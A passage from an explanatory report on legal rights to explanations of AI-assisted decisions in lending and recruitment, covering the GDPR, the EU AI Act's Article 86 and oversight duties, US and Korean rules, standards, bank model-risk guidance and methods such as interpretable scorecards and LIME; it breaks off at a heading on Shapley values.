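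The entitlement covers only decisions that the deployer took "on the basis of the output" of the system and that produce legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A legal effect is usually understood as one that creates, ends or changes someone's legal position, and most commentators think only unfavourable effects count. The person must also consider that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "they consider", she need not prove that an employer discriminated against her before she can ask for the information that might show it.

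The deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the process and of the "main elements" of the decision. A job applicant could learn from the first explanation that the software removed her before anyone read her application, or that it ranked her eleventh and a recruiter interviewed only ten people. The GDPR does not explicitly require this explanation of the system's role. The second explanation covers the whole decision, so it should include the recruiter's reasons as well as the software's.

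Article 86 does not mention the logic of the system, so there is some doubt about how much an explanation must reveal about how the model works. BEUC, a consumer lobby, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard carries over because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and both serve people who want to exercise their rights. It says the explanation should cover the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. The argument is reasonable, but the Court was interpreting the GDPR. An employer could reply that the "main elements" of a decision need not include the workings of the software behind it.

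EU or national law may create exceptions to the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere, so the GDPR takes precedence where both would apply. For lending, the EU's revised consumer credit directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets a consumer ask the lender for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. This is much broader than the GDPR's rule, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The woman whom the bank refused a loan may therefore do better under credit law than under either of the general rights, if the directive covers her type of loan.

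### When a human takes the final decision

Recruitment has no such special rule, so it is easier to see there what Article 86 adds. That depends on how the recruiter uses the software.

| How the employer uses the software | GDPR explanation | Article 86 explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below a cut-off and nobody reads the applications | Yes | Gives way to the GDPR |
| A recruiter signs the rejections but follows the ranking in nearly every case | Probably, after SCHUFA | Fills any gap the GDPR leaves |
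| A recruiter weighs the ranking against the application and an interview | Probably not | Probably |
| It only puts applications into a common format | No | No |

*The table assumes that the software processes personal data and that Article 86 applies.*

The main gain is in the third row, which probably describes a common arrangement, but the wording is also least certain there. Recital 171, part of the Act's introductory text, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Read strictly, this would exclude cases where a recruiter gave the ranking real but limited weight, and Article 86 would add little to what the GDPR already provides after SCHUFA. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the legislator cannot have intended a right with no added value, so they would include any use of the system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the outcome. This is the better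 reading, because an applicant cannot know how much weight the ranking had without being told.

Article 86 may also help where a system processes no personal data. AlgoSoc gives the example of worker-management software that uses anonymised or aggregated information. The GDPR would not apply, but the resulting decision might still deprive someone of a shift or a promotion.

An affected person can only use the right if she knows that AI played a part. Article 26(11) of the Act therefore requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty is broader than Article 86 because it also covers decisions without serious effects and decisions the system only helped make. Some deployers will stay silent anyway. Wendehorst and Dorffner think a company should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective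 signs that it used such a system, such as most companies in its sector using one. They add that courts should not demand too much, since a company that used no AI would struggle to prove it.

### Has the right applied since August 2026?

On a plain reading of the amended Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, kept that date as the Act's general starting date. For the uses listed in Annex III, the new Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, in a section on remedies.

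The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have been left out of the delay to December 2027 by an accident of drafting. Legal commentators have observed that it would sit more naturally beside Article 26, with the deployers' other duties. Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, which was delayed, so the right would have been delayed too if the drafters had put it there. On the other hand, the delay was partly meant to allow for late technical standards, and an employer doesn't need those standards to tell an applicant what part a ranking played in a decision.

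One objection to the plain reading is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply until December 2027. On this view, no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody has to explain a decision under Article 86. A supporter of the right can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so people can already tell which systems it means.

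The second objection is harder to answer because it rests on Article 111(2), the transitional rule that exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. The rule covers "operators", who include deployers, and exempts them from "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act apart from the prohibited practices. Every system in use today went into service before December 2027. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026 but does not yet oblige any current deployer to explain anything. The best reply is that the recital on this rule is mainly about sparing providers new certification and design requirements, which have little to do with answering a person's request for an explanation. That may persuade a court, but the text of the article favours the deployer.

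Law firms' accounts differ, but two support the view that Article 86 already applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says the delay covers only Chapter III and leaves other obligations for high-risk systems untouched. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns companies not to assume that everything has been postponed and advises them to check the date of each provision. The date of 2 August 2026 given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* before the amendment also supports this view, because the amendment did not change it.

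Reed Smith (2026), by contrast, leaves Article 86 out of its list of what began to apply in August and treats the Annex III rules as starting in December 2027. The German firm SZA and the Slovenian regulator AKOS also describe these rules as postponed, without distinguishing between chapters. White & Case, SRD Rechtsanwälte and Reed Smith do not mention Article 86 at all, but a short client briefing may omit a provision for lack of space, so it would be too much to call this a debate. Still, a company that relied on Reed Smith's list would not learn that it might already have to answer requests for an explanation.

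The delay weakens the right even if the plain reading is correct. The duty to tell people about the use of a high-risk system is in Article 26, so it does not apply until December 2027. For sixteen months, an applicant may have a right to an explanation while the employer has no duty under that article to tell her it used such a system. A careful employer would answer requests now, since an honest reply takes little effort and the legal position is uncertain. Until the duty applies, most people will have to rely on the GDPR.

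### The pending change to Article 22

Article 22 and the two judgments stand for now, but the GDPR may change. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to it in the same package as the AI Act delay. The EU institutions then split off the AI part and passed it quickly to beat the August deadline. In August 2026, White & Case reported that the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the rest. The German security consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

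The Commission's text would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into rules on when organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank would then find it easier to justify automatic refusals, because it would no longer matter that it could have hired more loan officers. The proposal does not remove the duty in Article 15 to provide meaningful information. More people might therefore receive automated decisions while keeping the same right to ask about them, though the negotiators could still change any of this.

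### How the United States and South Korea compare

American credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusals long before machine learning became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify a rejected applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards or her failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a model, a loan officer or a committee made the decision, so the European dispute over whether a decision was "solely" automated does not arise.

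An American notice can give much less detail than a European explanation, though. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how much it mattered. In Europe, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it used that information. The phrase may be enough for an applicant who wants to correct an error, but it is a poor substitute for a counterfactual explanation if the applicant wants to know what to change.

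The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason. For example, "purchasing history" may be too vague if a model marks someone down for particular purchases. The circulars are the bureau's interpretation of a duty that comes from the statute. If the bureau withdrew both, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, but they would have more room to argue about how specific to be.

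South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on businesses that supply or use "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for recruitment and loan screening. The duties depend on the type of system and apply whether or not an applicant has been refused. The businesses must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train the system. Neither Article 86 nor American credit law mentions training data. The Act also states a general principle that affected persons should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation.

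The biggest difference from the American position is that the Korean duties apply only as far as explanation is technically feasible. A Korean lender with an opaque model can argue that no fuller explanation is possible, while in the bureau's view an American lender should not use the same model for credit decisions. It is too early to tell how much businesses will rely on this limit, because the Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Koreans also have a separate right, under their data protection law, to ask about fully automated decisions.

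### Who carries the burden

Most of these rights apply only when a person makes a request. Critics object that this leaves the work to the people least able to do it. An applicant must first discover that a machine was involved, then work out which law applies and whom to ask. She must then understand the reply, notice if it is evasive or false, and complain or sue if it is. People give up at every stage, and those with little money, little free time or a poor command of the language are likely to give up first. They are often the same people whose benefits, credit or job applications a system has put in doubt.

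The Austrian customer's experience bears this out. She won a final court decision, had to go to a second court to enforce it, and then had to wait for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on what the company had to tell her. The contract was worth €10 a month. One case cannot show how often people use the right, but few seem likely to go so far. Any damages are also likely to be small. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that damages for a missing explanation require a loss, which will mainly be a reduced chance of challenging the decision itself. Such a loss is hard to prove or value. The Act also lets people complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this counts as a remedy.

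BEUC accepts much of this and wants the right to depend less on the applicant. It asks the EU to issue guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thought it owed no explanation would have to say why within a short deadline. People could then take an unsatisfactory answer to the authority. American lenders already have to write to every applicant they refuse, so the idea seems practical, though businesses would object to the cost of explaining thousands of decisions that nobody had questioned. If guidelines could not fix the law's weaknesses, BEUC would want the law changed.

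The right to request an explanation can also protect people who never use it, if companies prepare for the few who do. BEUC expects the prospect of scrutiny to discourage discriminatory criteria that would otherwise stay hidden. This is plausible, though it depends on enough people asking, or on an authority taking an interest when they do. The Austrian case is a better example. The Court's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU, so one customer's case changed what every credit agency there has to tell the people it scores.

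Even if people make good use of their right to an explanation, no guideline can make one applicant's letter reveal a pattern of discrimination. The amended AI Act therefore lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. They can investigate without waiting for a complaint from an applicant who may not know that software ranked her, but they will still not tell her why she didn't get the job.

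## What professionals who use and oversee a system must be told

A recruiter who must explain a rejection, or decide whether to overrule a ranking, depends on what the maker of the software has told her employer. The EU AI Act regulates this information in four articles, which apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. The provider must document its system for the authorities, write instructions for the organisations that will use it (the deployers), and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must then appoint those people. They must be able to "interpret" what the system produces, but the Act does not define the word, and the cost of compliance depends heavily on what it means.

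### From the provider to the loan officer

Suppose a software firm sells a bank a model that scores loan applications. Under Article 11, the firm must draw up technical documentation before it sells the model. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, what the firm designed it to optimise for, the relevance of its different parameters, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The firm must also assess which technical measures deployers need in order to interpret the outputs. If the firm thinks loan officers don't need an explanation of each score, a regulator can look for its reasons in this assessment.

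The bank may never see the file, because providers write it for national authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form.

The bank does receive instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", although a concise document is rarely complete. They must cover the system's purpose, the accuracy the bank can expect, circumstances that may reduce it, foreseeable risks and the oversight measures. They must also cover performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". A loan officer could learn from this information that the score is unreliable for self-employed applicants, but the provider first judges whether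 to include it.

Article 13 does not fix the level of detail either. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, notes that providers need to share only selected information from the technical documentation. He sees some merit in this, because a shorter text is easier to understand and protects trade secrets, but he warns that a summary must keep enough detail to inform the deployer. He suggests building on model cards, a common format for describing a model's intended uses, limits, training data and test results. Most cards cover only the model, so he would add how the rest of the system processes the model's output. In the bank's case, this might be a rule that turns every score under 500 into a refusal. He would also have providers list the changes in each new version, including any new risks.

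The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the firm to design and supply the system so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, "correctly interpret" its output, override it and stop it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the firm should identify suitable oversight measures before release. It may build them into the product or leave them for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the scoring software could require a written reason before anyone refuses a self-employed applicant, or the firm could advise the bank to have a colleague check such cases.

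The rule for remote biometric identification is the only one of these oversight requirements that includes a number, and nothing as easy to check applies to loans or recruitment. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A provider cannot avoid these duties by saying that a human makes the final decision. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must arrange for human oversight, so having it cannot stop a system from being classed as high-risk.

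The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because an officer who needs a manager's permission to depart from a score may soon stop asking. The article sets no minimum time per case, lets the bank organise its own staff, and does not require it to pass the instructions on to the loan officer. She may learn about the system's weakness with self-employed applicants in a training course, or the bank may assign oversight to someone else and give her only the score.

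A more general duty to train staff has become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they only have to take measures that support AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 keeps its stricter wording, but it covers only the people who oversee high-risk systems.

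### Does "interpret" mean "explain"?

Suppose the loan officer sees a score of 480 for a self-employed applicant, just below the cut-off of 500. On a narrow reading of the Act, which requires transparency, she can interpret the score if she knows what it predicts, how often such predictions are wrong, and that the model is less accurate for self-employed people. On a wider reading, which requires an explanation of each output, she also needs to know what lowered this applicant's score.

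The wording of Article 13 favours the narrow reading. The instructions must include information for interpreting outputs, and for any features that help explain them, only "where applicable". That qualification would serve little purpose if every high-risk system had to come with an explanation of each output. The provider also writes the instructions before the bank receives its first application, so they can describe how to read scores in general but not why a particular applicant received a given score. Recital 20, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "suitable ways in which to interpret" an output in AI literacy, which suggests that the drafters meant something people learn in advance.

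Supporters of the wider reading can point to the first paragraph of Article 13, which requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", without the qualifier "where applicable". They can also cite Recital 27, quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, which describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, which states that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". Recitals can guide a court's interpretation, but they create no duties of their own.

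The best argument against the narrow reading comes from Article 14, which says the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard an output. A loan officer who knows that the model gets one in five self-employed applicants wrong still does not know whether it is wrong about the applicant she is considering. If she could see that the model had treated an irregular income as a missing one, she would have grounds to overrule it. Someone defending the narrow reading could reply that she can look for such errors herself in the application. That reply is reasonable for a loan file but weaker for a system that ranks 3,000 job applications.

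Under Article 14, providers must also take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", but the text does not specify whether this means available in the product or on the market. On the first reading, a provider that built no such tools has nothing to take into account. On the second, a provider would need a reason for leaving out tools available on the market.

A deployer can hardly explain a decision to the person affected, as Article 86 can require, if it does not understand the output behind it. But Article 13 links the required degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of its own chapter, and Article 86 is in another chapter. So a bank may owe an applicant an explanation without having a clear right to obtain the necessary information from its supplier, and it would be wise to put that right in the contract.

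Schnurr takes a position between the two. He thinks information about a system's capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the duty, but closer study of particular fields may show that some uses need an interpretable model or post hoc explanations. Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com and two national regulators supported the project that produced his paper, and his general rule would save providers a good deal of work. He does give technical reasons for it, warning, like the OECD, that simpler models are often less accurate and noting that post hoc methods also have limitations.

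Schnurr's compromise is sensible, and another of his observations suggests where the exceptions should be. A developer can compare a diagnostic tool's results with patients' confirmed diagnoses. In recruitment, Schnurr notes, it is unclear what would make the choice of a candidate accurate, so nobody can calculate a convincing error rate for recruiters to rely on. Knowing the system's limits helps them less when its rankings are so hard to check, which makes the case for explaining individual outputs stronger in recruitment than for a well-tested diagnostic tool. Later sections consider whether such explanations are accurate and whether people decide better with them.

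### How standards would turn the words into tests

An inspector cannot directly measure whether a system is "sufficiently transparent". EU product law addresses this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

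Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards, but the European Commission's list of technical documentation requires a provider that has applied none to describe in detail how it met each requirement. For most of the listed uses, including credit and recruitment, providers assess their own compliance before sale, so a standard may be the only external benchmark they use.

A standard could also settle the dispute over what "interpret" means long before a court does. If the standard required only a statement of the system's limits, few providers would pay to do more. A court could still find that the standard fell short of the law, but only if someone brought a case.

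The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The Commission's 2023 request called for technical specifications on all three, with instructions for use that suit different kinds of user. An engineer working on the loan model would have to produce a logging function (covered in "Monitoring a system after release"), instructions that the bank's staff can follow, and working controls for overriding a score or stopping the system. Until the standard is final, she cannot be sure whether the screen must also show reasons for each score.

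ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification on explainability and interpretability, is already available. It describes why different people seek explanations and which methods may serve their aims at each stage of a system's life. An engineer following it would record who needs to understand what, then choose methods to match. She might give the firm's developers a chart of the model's behaviour across thousands of loan applications, and give the loan officer a short list of what counted against one applicant. An auditor could then examine her choice of methods and the reasons for it. However, the specification doesn't set a level of explainability that a system must reach, and because it is not a harmonised standard, following it creates no presumption of conformity.

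The American standards agency NIST published something closer to a test in 2021, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the people receiving them should be able to understand them, and the reasons should accurately reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident. For the loan model, an engineer would produce a list of reasons for each score, a trial in which loan officers say what they take those reasons to mean, and a test of whether the reasons match how the model produced the score. She would also add a check that sends unfamiliar applications to a human without a score. NIST thus asked for both reasons for outputs and knowledge of the system's limits, which readers of the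 AI Act treat as alternatives.

The four principles were never binding and are now mainly of historical interest. NIST's central guidance is now its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is also voluntary and lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In a passage Schnurr quotes, NIST defines interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes", which is close to the narrow reading. He also quotes NIST's acknowledgement in the framework that there is no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness, so the European committee had no settled American test to copy.

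Whoever writes such a test has to specify what kind of explanation would pass. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) offers a way to do this by classifying explanations by source, depth and scope. The source is either the decision process itself or a post hoc method. Depth is how much the explanation covers. For a refused loan, a shallow explanation names income and missed payments as the factors, a deeper one shows how they combined to put the score under the cut-off, and the deepest also traces how the model learned from its training data to treat them that way. Scope is whether the explanation only justifies one decision or teaches a person how the system behaves more widely, for example by showing how much an input would have to change to alter the result.

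These distinctions make it much harder to meet a requirement with whatever explanation is easiest to produce. Without them, a list of factors guessed by another program could satisfy a requirement to "provide an explanation". Sheh and Monteath think a plausible rationalisation may be good enough when a service robot surprises its user. For compliance and accident investigation, they would require an explanation from the decision process itself, and would be extremely cautious about models that cannot readily supply one. They also warn that readers may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have, so the engineer has to label it.

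Human oversight is harder to test than documents because the result depends on people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. These risks are likely to include errors that a provider's own tests missed, and a checklist cannot show that a loan officer would catch them. A checklist can confirm that the screen displays a warning about automation bias, but the presence of a warning is only loosely related to whether anyone remains aware of the bias.

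A guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists "forced error" as a topic under awareness. The phrase appears to mean planting wrong outputs to test whether staff notice them, much as airport security managers put fake weapons in luggage. A bank could insert twenty deliberately wrong scores into a month's work and count how many its officers overruled. The count would help measure whether the system is "effectively overseen", though someone would still have to decide how many missed errors were too many.

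### Why late standards delayed the rules

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that date, leaving providers facing an August 2026 deadline for requirements that nobody had yet translated into specifications. The European Parliament and Council gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, arguing that keeping the original date would significantly raise the cost of compliance.

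The Commission's guidance was also late. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that on 19 May the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, after missing a February deadline. Those guidelines help a firm find out whether it has to comply, but not how to do so. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which the Commission planned to develop during 2026. The amendment now expressly requires the Commission to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

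Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time. Their case for delay is reasonable on engineering grounds, since a firm that redesigned its interface in 2026 might have to do it again once the standard appeared. But much of what a loan officer needs does not depend on a standard. A provider can already tell a bank how accurate its model was in tests and which applicants the model handles badly, and a bank can already give an officer the authority to overrule a score. Legislators postponed these easier duties along with the harder ones.

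### Clinical tools

Different duties may apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, for certain regulated products. The Commission may limit them only where product law already gives equivalent protection and overall protection does not fall. If it limits Article 13 for medical devices, a hospital would have to look to device law for some of the information that Article 13 would otherwise have required.

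In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. Under the principles, manufacturers should tell doctors about a device's intended use, its development, its performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. "When available" has much the same effect as "where applicable" in the AI Act. A manufacturer whose model has no readily explained logic can still follow the principles by being open about everything else.

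The three regulators are more specific about how information should reach people. They advise manufacturers to consider who needs it, when they need it in their work, and in what form. If a device performs poorly on images from older scanners, for example, a warning that appears when a radiologist opens such an image will help her more than the same warning in a manual, which she is unlikely to reread between scans. The AI Act's rules on instructions include little of this, although its requirement for suitable interface tools could cover it.

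American law also gives some software makers a reason to explain individual recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, certain software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption. For products that can qualify, this condition resembles the wider reading of "interpret", but makers that don't meet it face no penalty beyond having to comply with device law.

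In December 2023, the US health department finalised a rule requiring developers of certified electronic health record systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, with compliance due from January 2025. The attributes included the tool's purpose, the patients it was intended for, uses to avoid, the data behind it, the developer's approach to fairness, and the results of any outside validation. Doctors and nurses using the system had to be able to look up this information in plain language.

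A doctor alerted that a 15-year-old boy may be developing sepsis could learn from these attributes that the developer had trained and tested the tool only on adults, which would be a good reason to treat the alert with caution. She would not learn what in his record had triggered it. The rule therefore required detailed transparency without requiring an explanation of any single prediction, which shows that a regulator can make the narrow reading quite demanding. A developer could leave some items blank if the information did not exist, but a hospital could tell from the blank that nobody had validated the tool elsewhere.

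In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these disclosure requirements, which it likened to model cards, as part of a wide reduction in its certification rules. The proposal does not itself change the rules, but it came less than a year after the compliance date, which left little time to learn whether clinicians used the information. If clinicians seldom used it, that would be a better reason to show the most important attributes on the screen beside the alert than to drop the disclosures, because the people who choose a hospital's software also need to know how each product performed and have more time to read.

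### Bank models

Bank supervisors have worried about opaque models for longer than AI legislators have. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which became a reference point for the industry. The two agencies asked banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough independence and standing to get changes made.

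SR 11-7 required validators to examine whether a model's design and assumptions were sound, monitor whether it kept working as intended, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The documentation had to let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked and what its limits were. This demanding standard serves the validator. A loan officer might benefit from a better model without ever seeing the validator's report.

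The first of these tasks is the hardest with machine learning. A validator can ask an analyst why a formula includes income and gives it a certain weight, but when a model has learned thousands of interacting weights from past loans, there may be nobody who chose them and can defend the choice. Validators can still compare predictions with outcomes, but a model can predict well for years for a bad reason and then fail when conditions change. If a bank buys its model, the vendor may also refuse to reveal how it works. The 2011 guidance accepted that banks would then have to rely more on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparisons with other models.

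Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues (2025) ask whether such rules suit complex models in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They find that international standards on model risk are mostly high-level, and that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance, often focused on models that banks use for regulatory purposes. Many of these documents never mention explainability but imply it by requiring banks to document, validate and independently review their models. A bank would struggle to do any of this properly for a model that its own experts cannot explain.

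On a strict reading of the existing rules, banks should perhaps not use the most complex models for important decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest instead that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided banks assess the risks and add safeguards. They point out that requiring banks to add a post hoc explanation method would not solve the problem, because these methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. When banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set an output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the required capital.

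This arrangement is reasonable for capital. If the model is wrong, the floor still leaves the bank with some capital to absorb losses, and nobody outside the bank needs to know why the model produced a particular figure. The arrangement does not work as well for lending decisions, because no floor protects an applicant whom a model has wrongly marked as a bad risk, and she may be entitled to reasons however well the model performs on average.

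Existing financial rules cover only part of what the AI Act requires of European banks. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a bank meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The article makes no such allowance for human oversight, so even a bank with an excellent validation department must find loan officers or other staff with the competence and authority to disagree with a score, and give them the support they need to do it.

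## How explanations are computed

A loan officer who doubts a score and an applicant who wants to contest it both need to know what produced it. The bank can use a model that people can read directly, or keep a more complicated one and run a second program to explain individual results. Explanation programs differ in what they explain about a result, so the bank's choice affects what the officer and the applicant can learn.

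A tiny loan model with two inputs makes the differences easy to check by hand:

Score = 2 + 0.5 × income − 1.5 × missed payments

Income is in units of €10,000 a year, and the bank approves anyone who scores 3 or more. One applicant earns €40,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the bank refuses her. Applicants on average earn €50,000 and have missed 0.4 payments, which gives an average score of 3.9.

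### Models that people can read

The loan formula is already an interpretable model. If the bank doubles every number to remove the fractions, it becomes a scorecard: start with 4 points, add 1 for every €10,000 of income, subtract 3 for each missed payment, and approve at 6. The applicant has 5 points, and she can check the sum herself.

The same rule can be written as a small decision tree, a series of simple questions. An applicant with no missed payments needs an income of €20,000, one with a single missed payment needs €50,000, and one with two needs €80,000. Each missed payment raises the required income by €30,000, which is much harder to see in the formula.

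A third form, the generalised additive model, replaces the fixed weights with curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write it as a sum with one curve for each input:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

For the loan, the income curve might rise steadily to €80,000 and then flatten, because past borrowers who earned more than that were no more likely to repay than those who earned €80,000. A loan officer can read an applicant's points for income off one chart and for missed payments off another, then add them up.

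To build any of these models, an analyst needs records of past loans and a view of how complicated the result may be. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, expresses the trade as a single quantity to minimise:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size is the number of rules, or of end points in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of past cases. Older tree-building programs add conditions one at a time without re-evaluating the whole tree, so they may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. The best list of rules for predicting re-arrest in data from Broward County, Florida, had three rules, and a newer algorithm called CORELS found it in less than a minute.

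Once a small model exists, explaining its decisions takes almost no extra work. Building it is harder, because finding the best small model is a difficult computing problem and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Even a small model may be hard to read. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, warn that as few as ten parameters make a model difficult to analyse, and that people wrongly assume transparent models are free of bias. A scorecard that deducts points for living in a poor district is still unfair, though an auditor can see the rule responsible.

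### LIME: a simple copy of one small region

Even when nobody can read the bank's model, a program can find out how it treats applicants similar to a given one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for this called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the program only has to send inputs to the model and read the outputs. LIME relies on the fact that a complicated model may behave simply across a small range of inputs, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

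For the refused applicant, LIME would work roughly as follows:

1. It takes her application, with an income of 4 and one missed payment.
2. It invents a large number of variations, such as €35,000 with one missed payment, €45,000 with none, and €40,000 with two.
3. It asks the bank's model to score each one. Those three score 2.25, 4.25 and 1.
4. It gives more weight to the variations that most resemble her application.
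5. It fits a short linear formula to the weighted results and reports the coefficients.

Here LIME would calculate that each extra €10,000 adds 0.5 and each missed payment subtracts 1.5, because the loan model has the same slopes everywhere. A more complicated model would have different slopes near different applicants, so someone who earned €100,000 might get quite different figures.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

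L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the weighted squared difference between the scores from the bank's model f and those from g. The weights π shrink as a variation gets further from the applicant, at a rate someone has to choose. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of inputs in the explanation.

The same steps work for text if the program removes words, and for images if it greys out patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the model on posts from other sources, which the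 accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

LIME's running time depends mainly on how quickly the model produces a score. In 2016, on a laptop, LIME took under three seconds with 5,000 variations to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and around ten minutes for an image network. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Greying out patches cannot reveal that a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint. And if the model's scores curve sharply even close to the applicant, no straight line will describe them well. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the variations, and a bank that uses it should include that measurement with the explanation.

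### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

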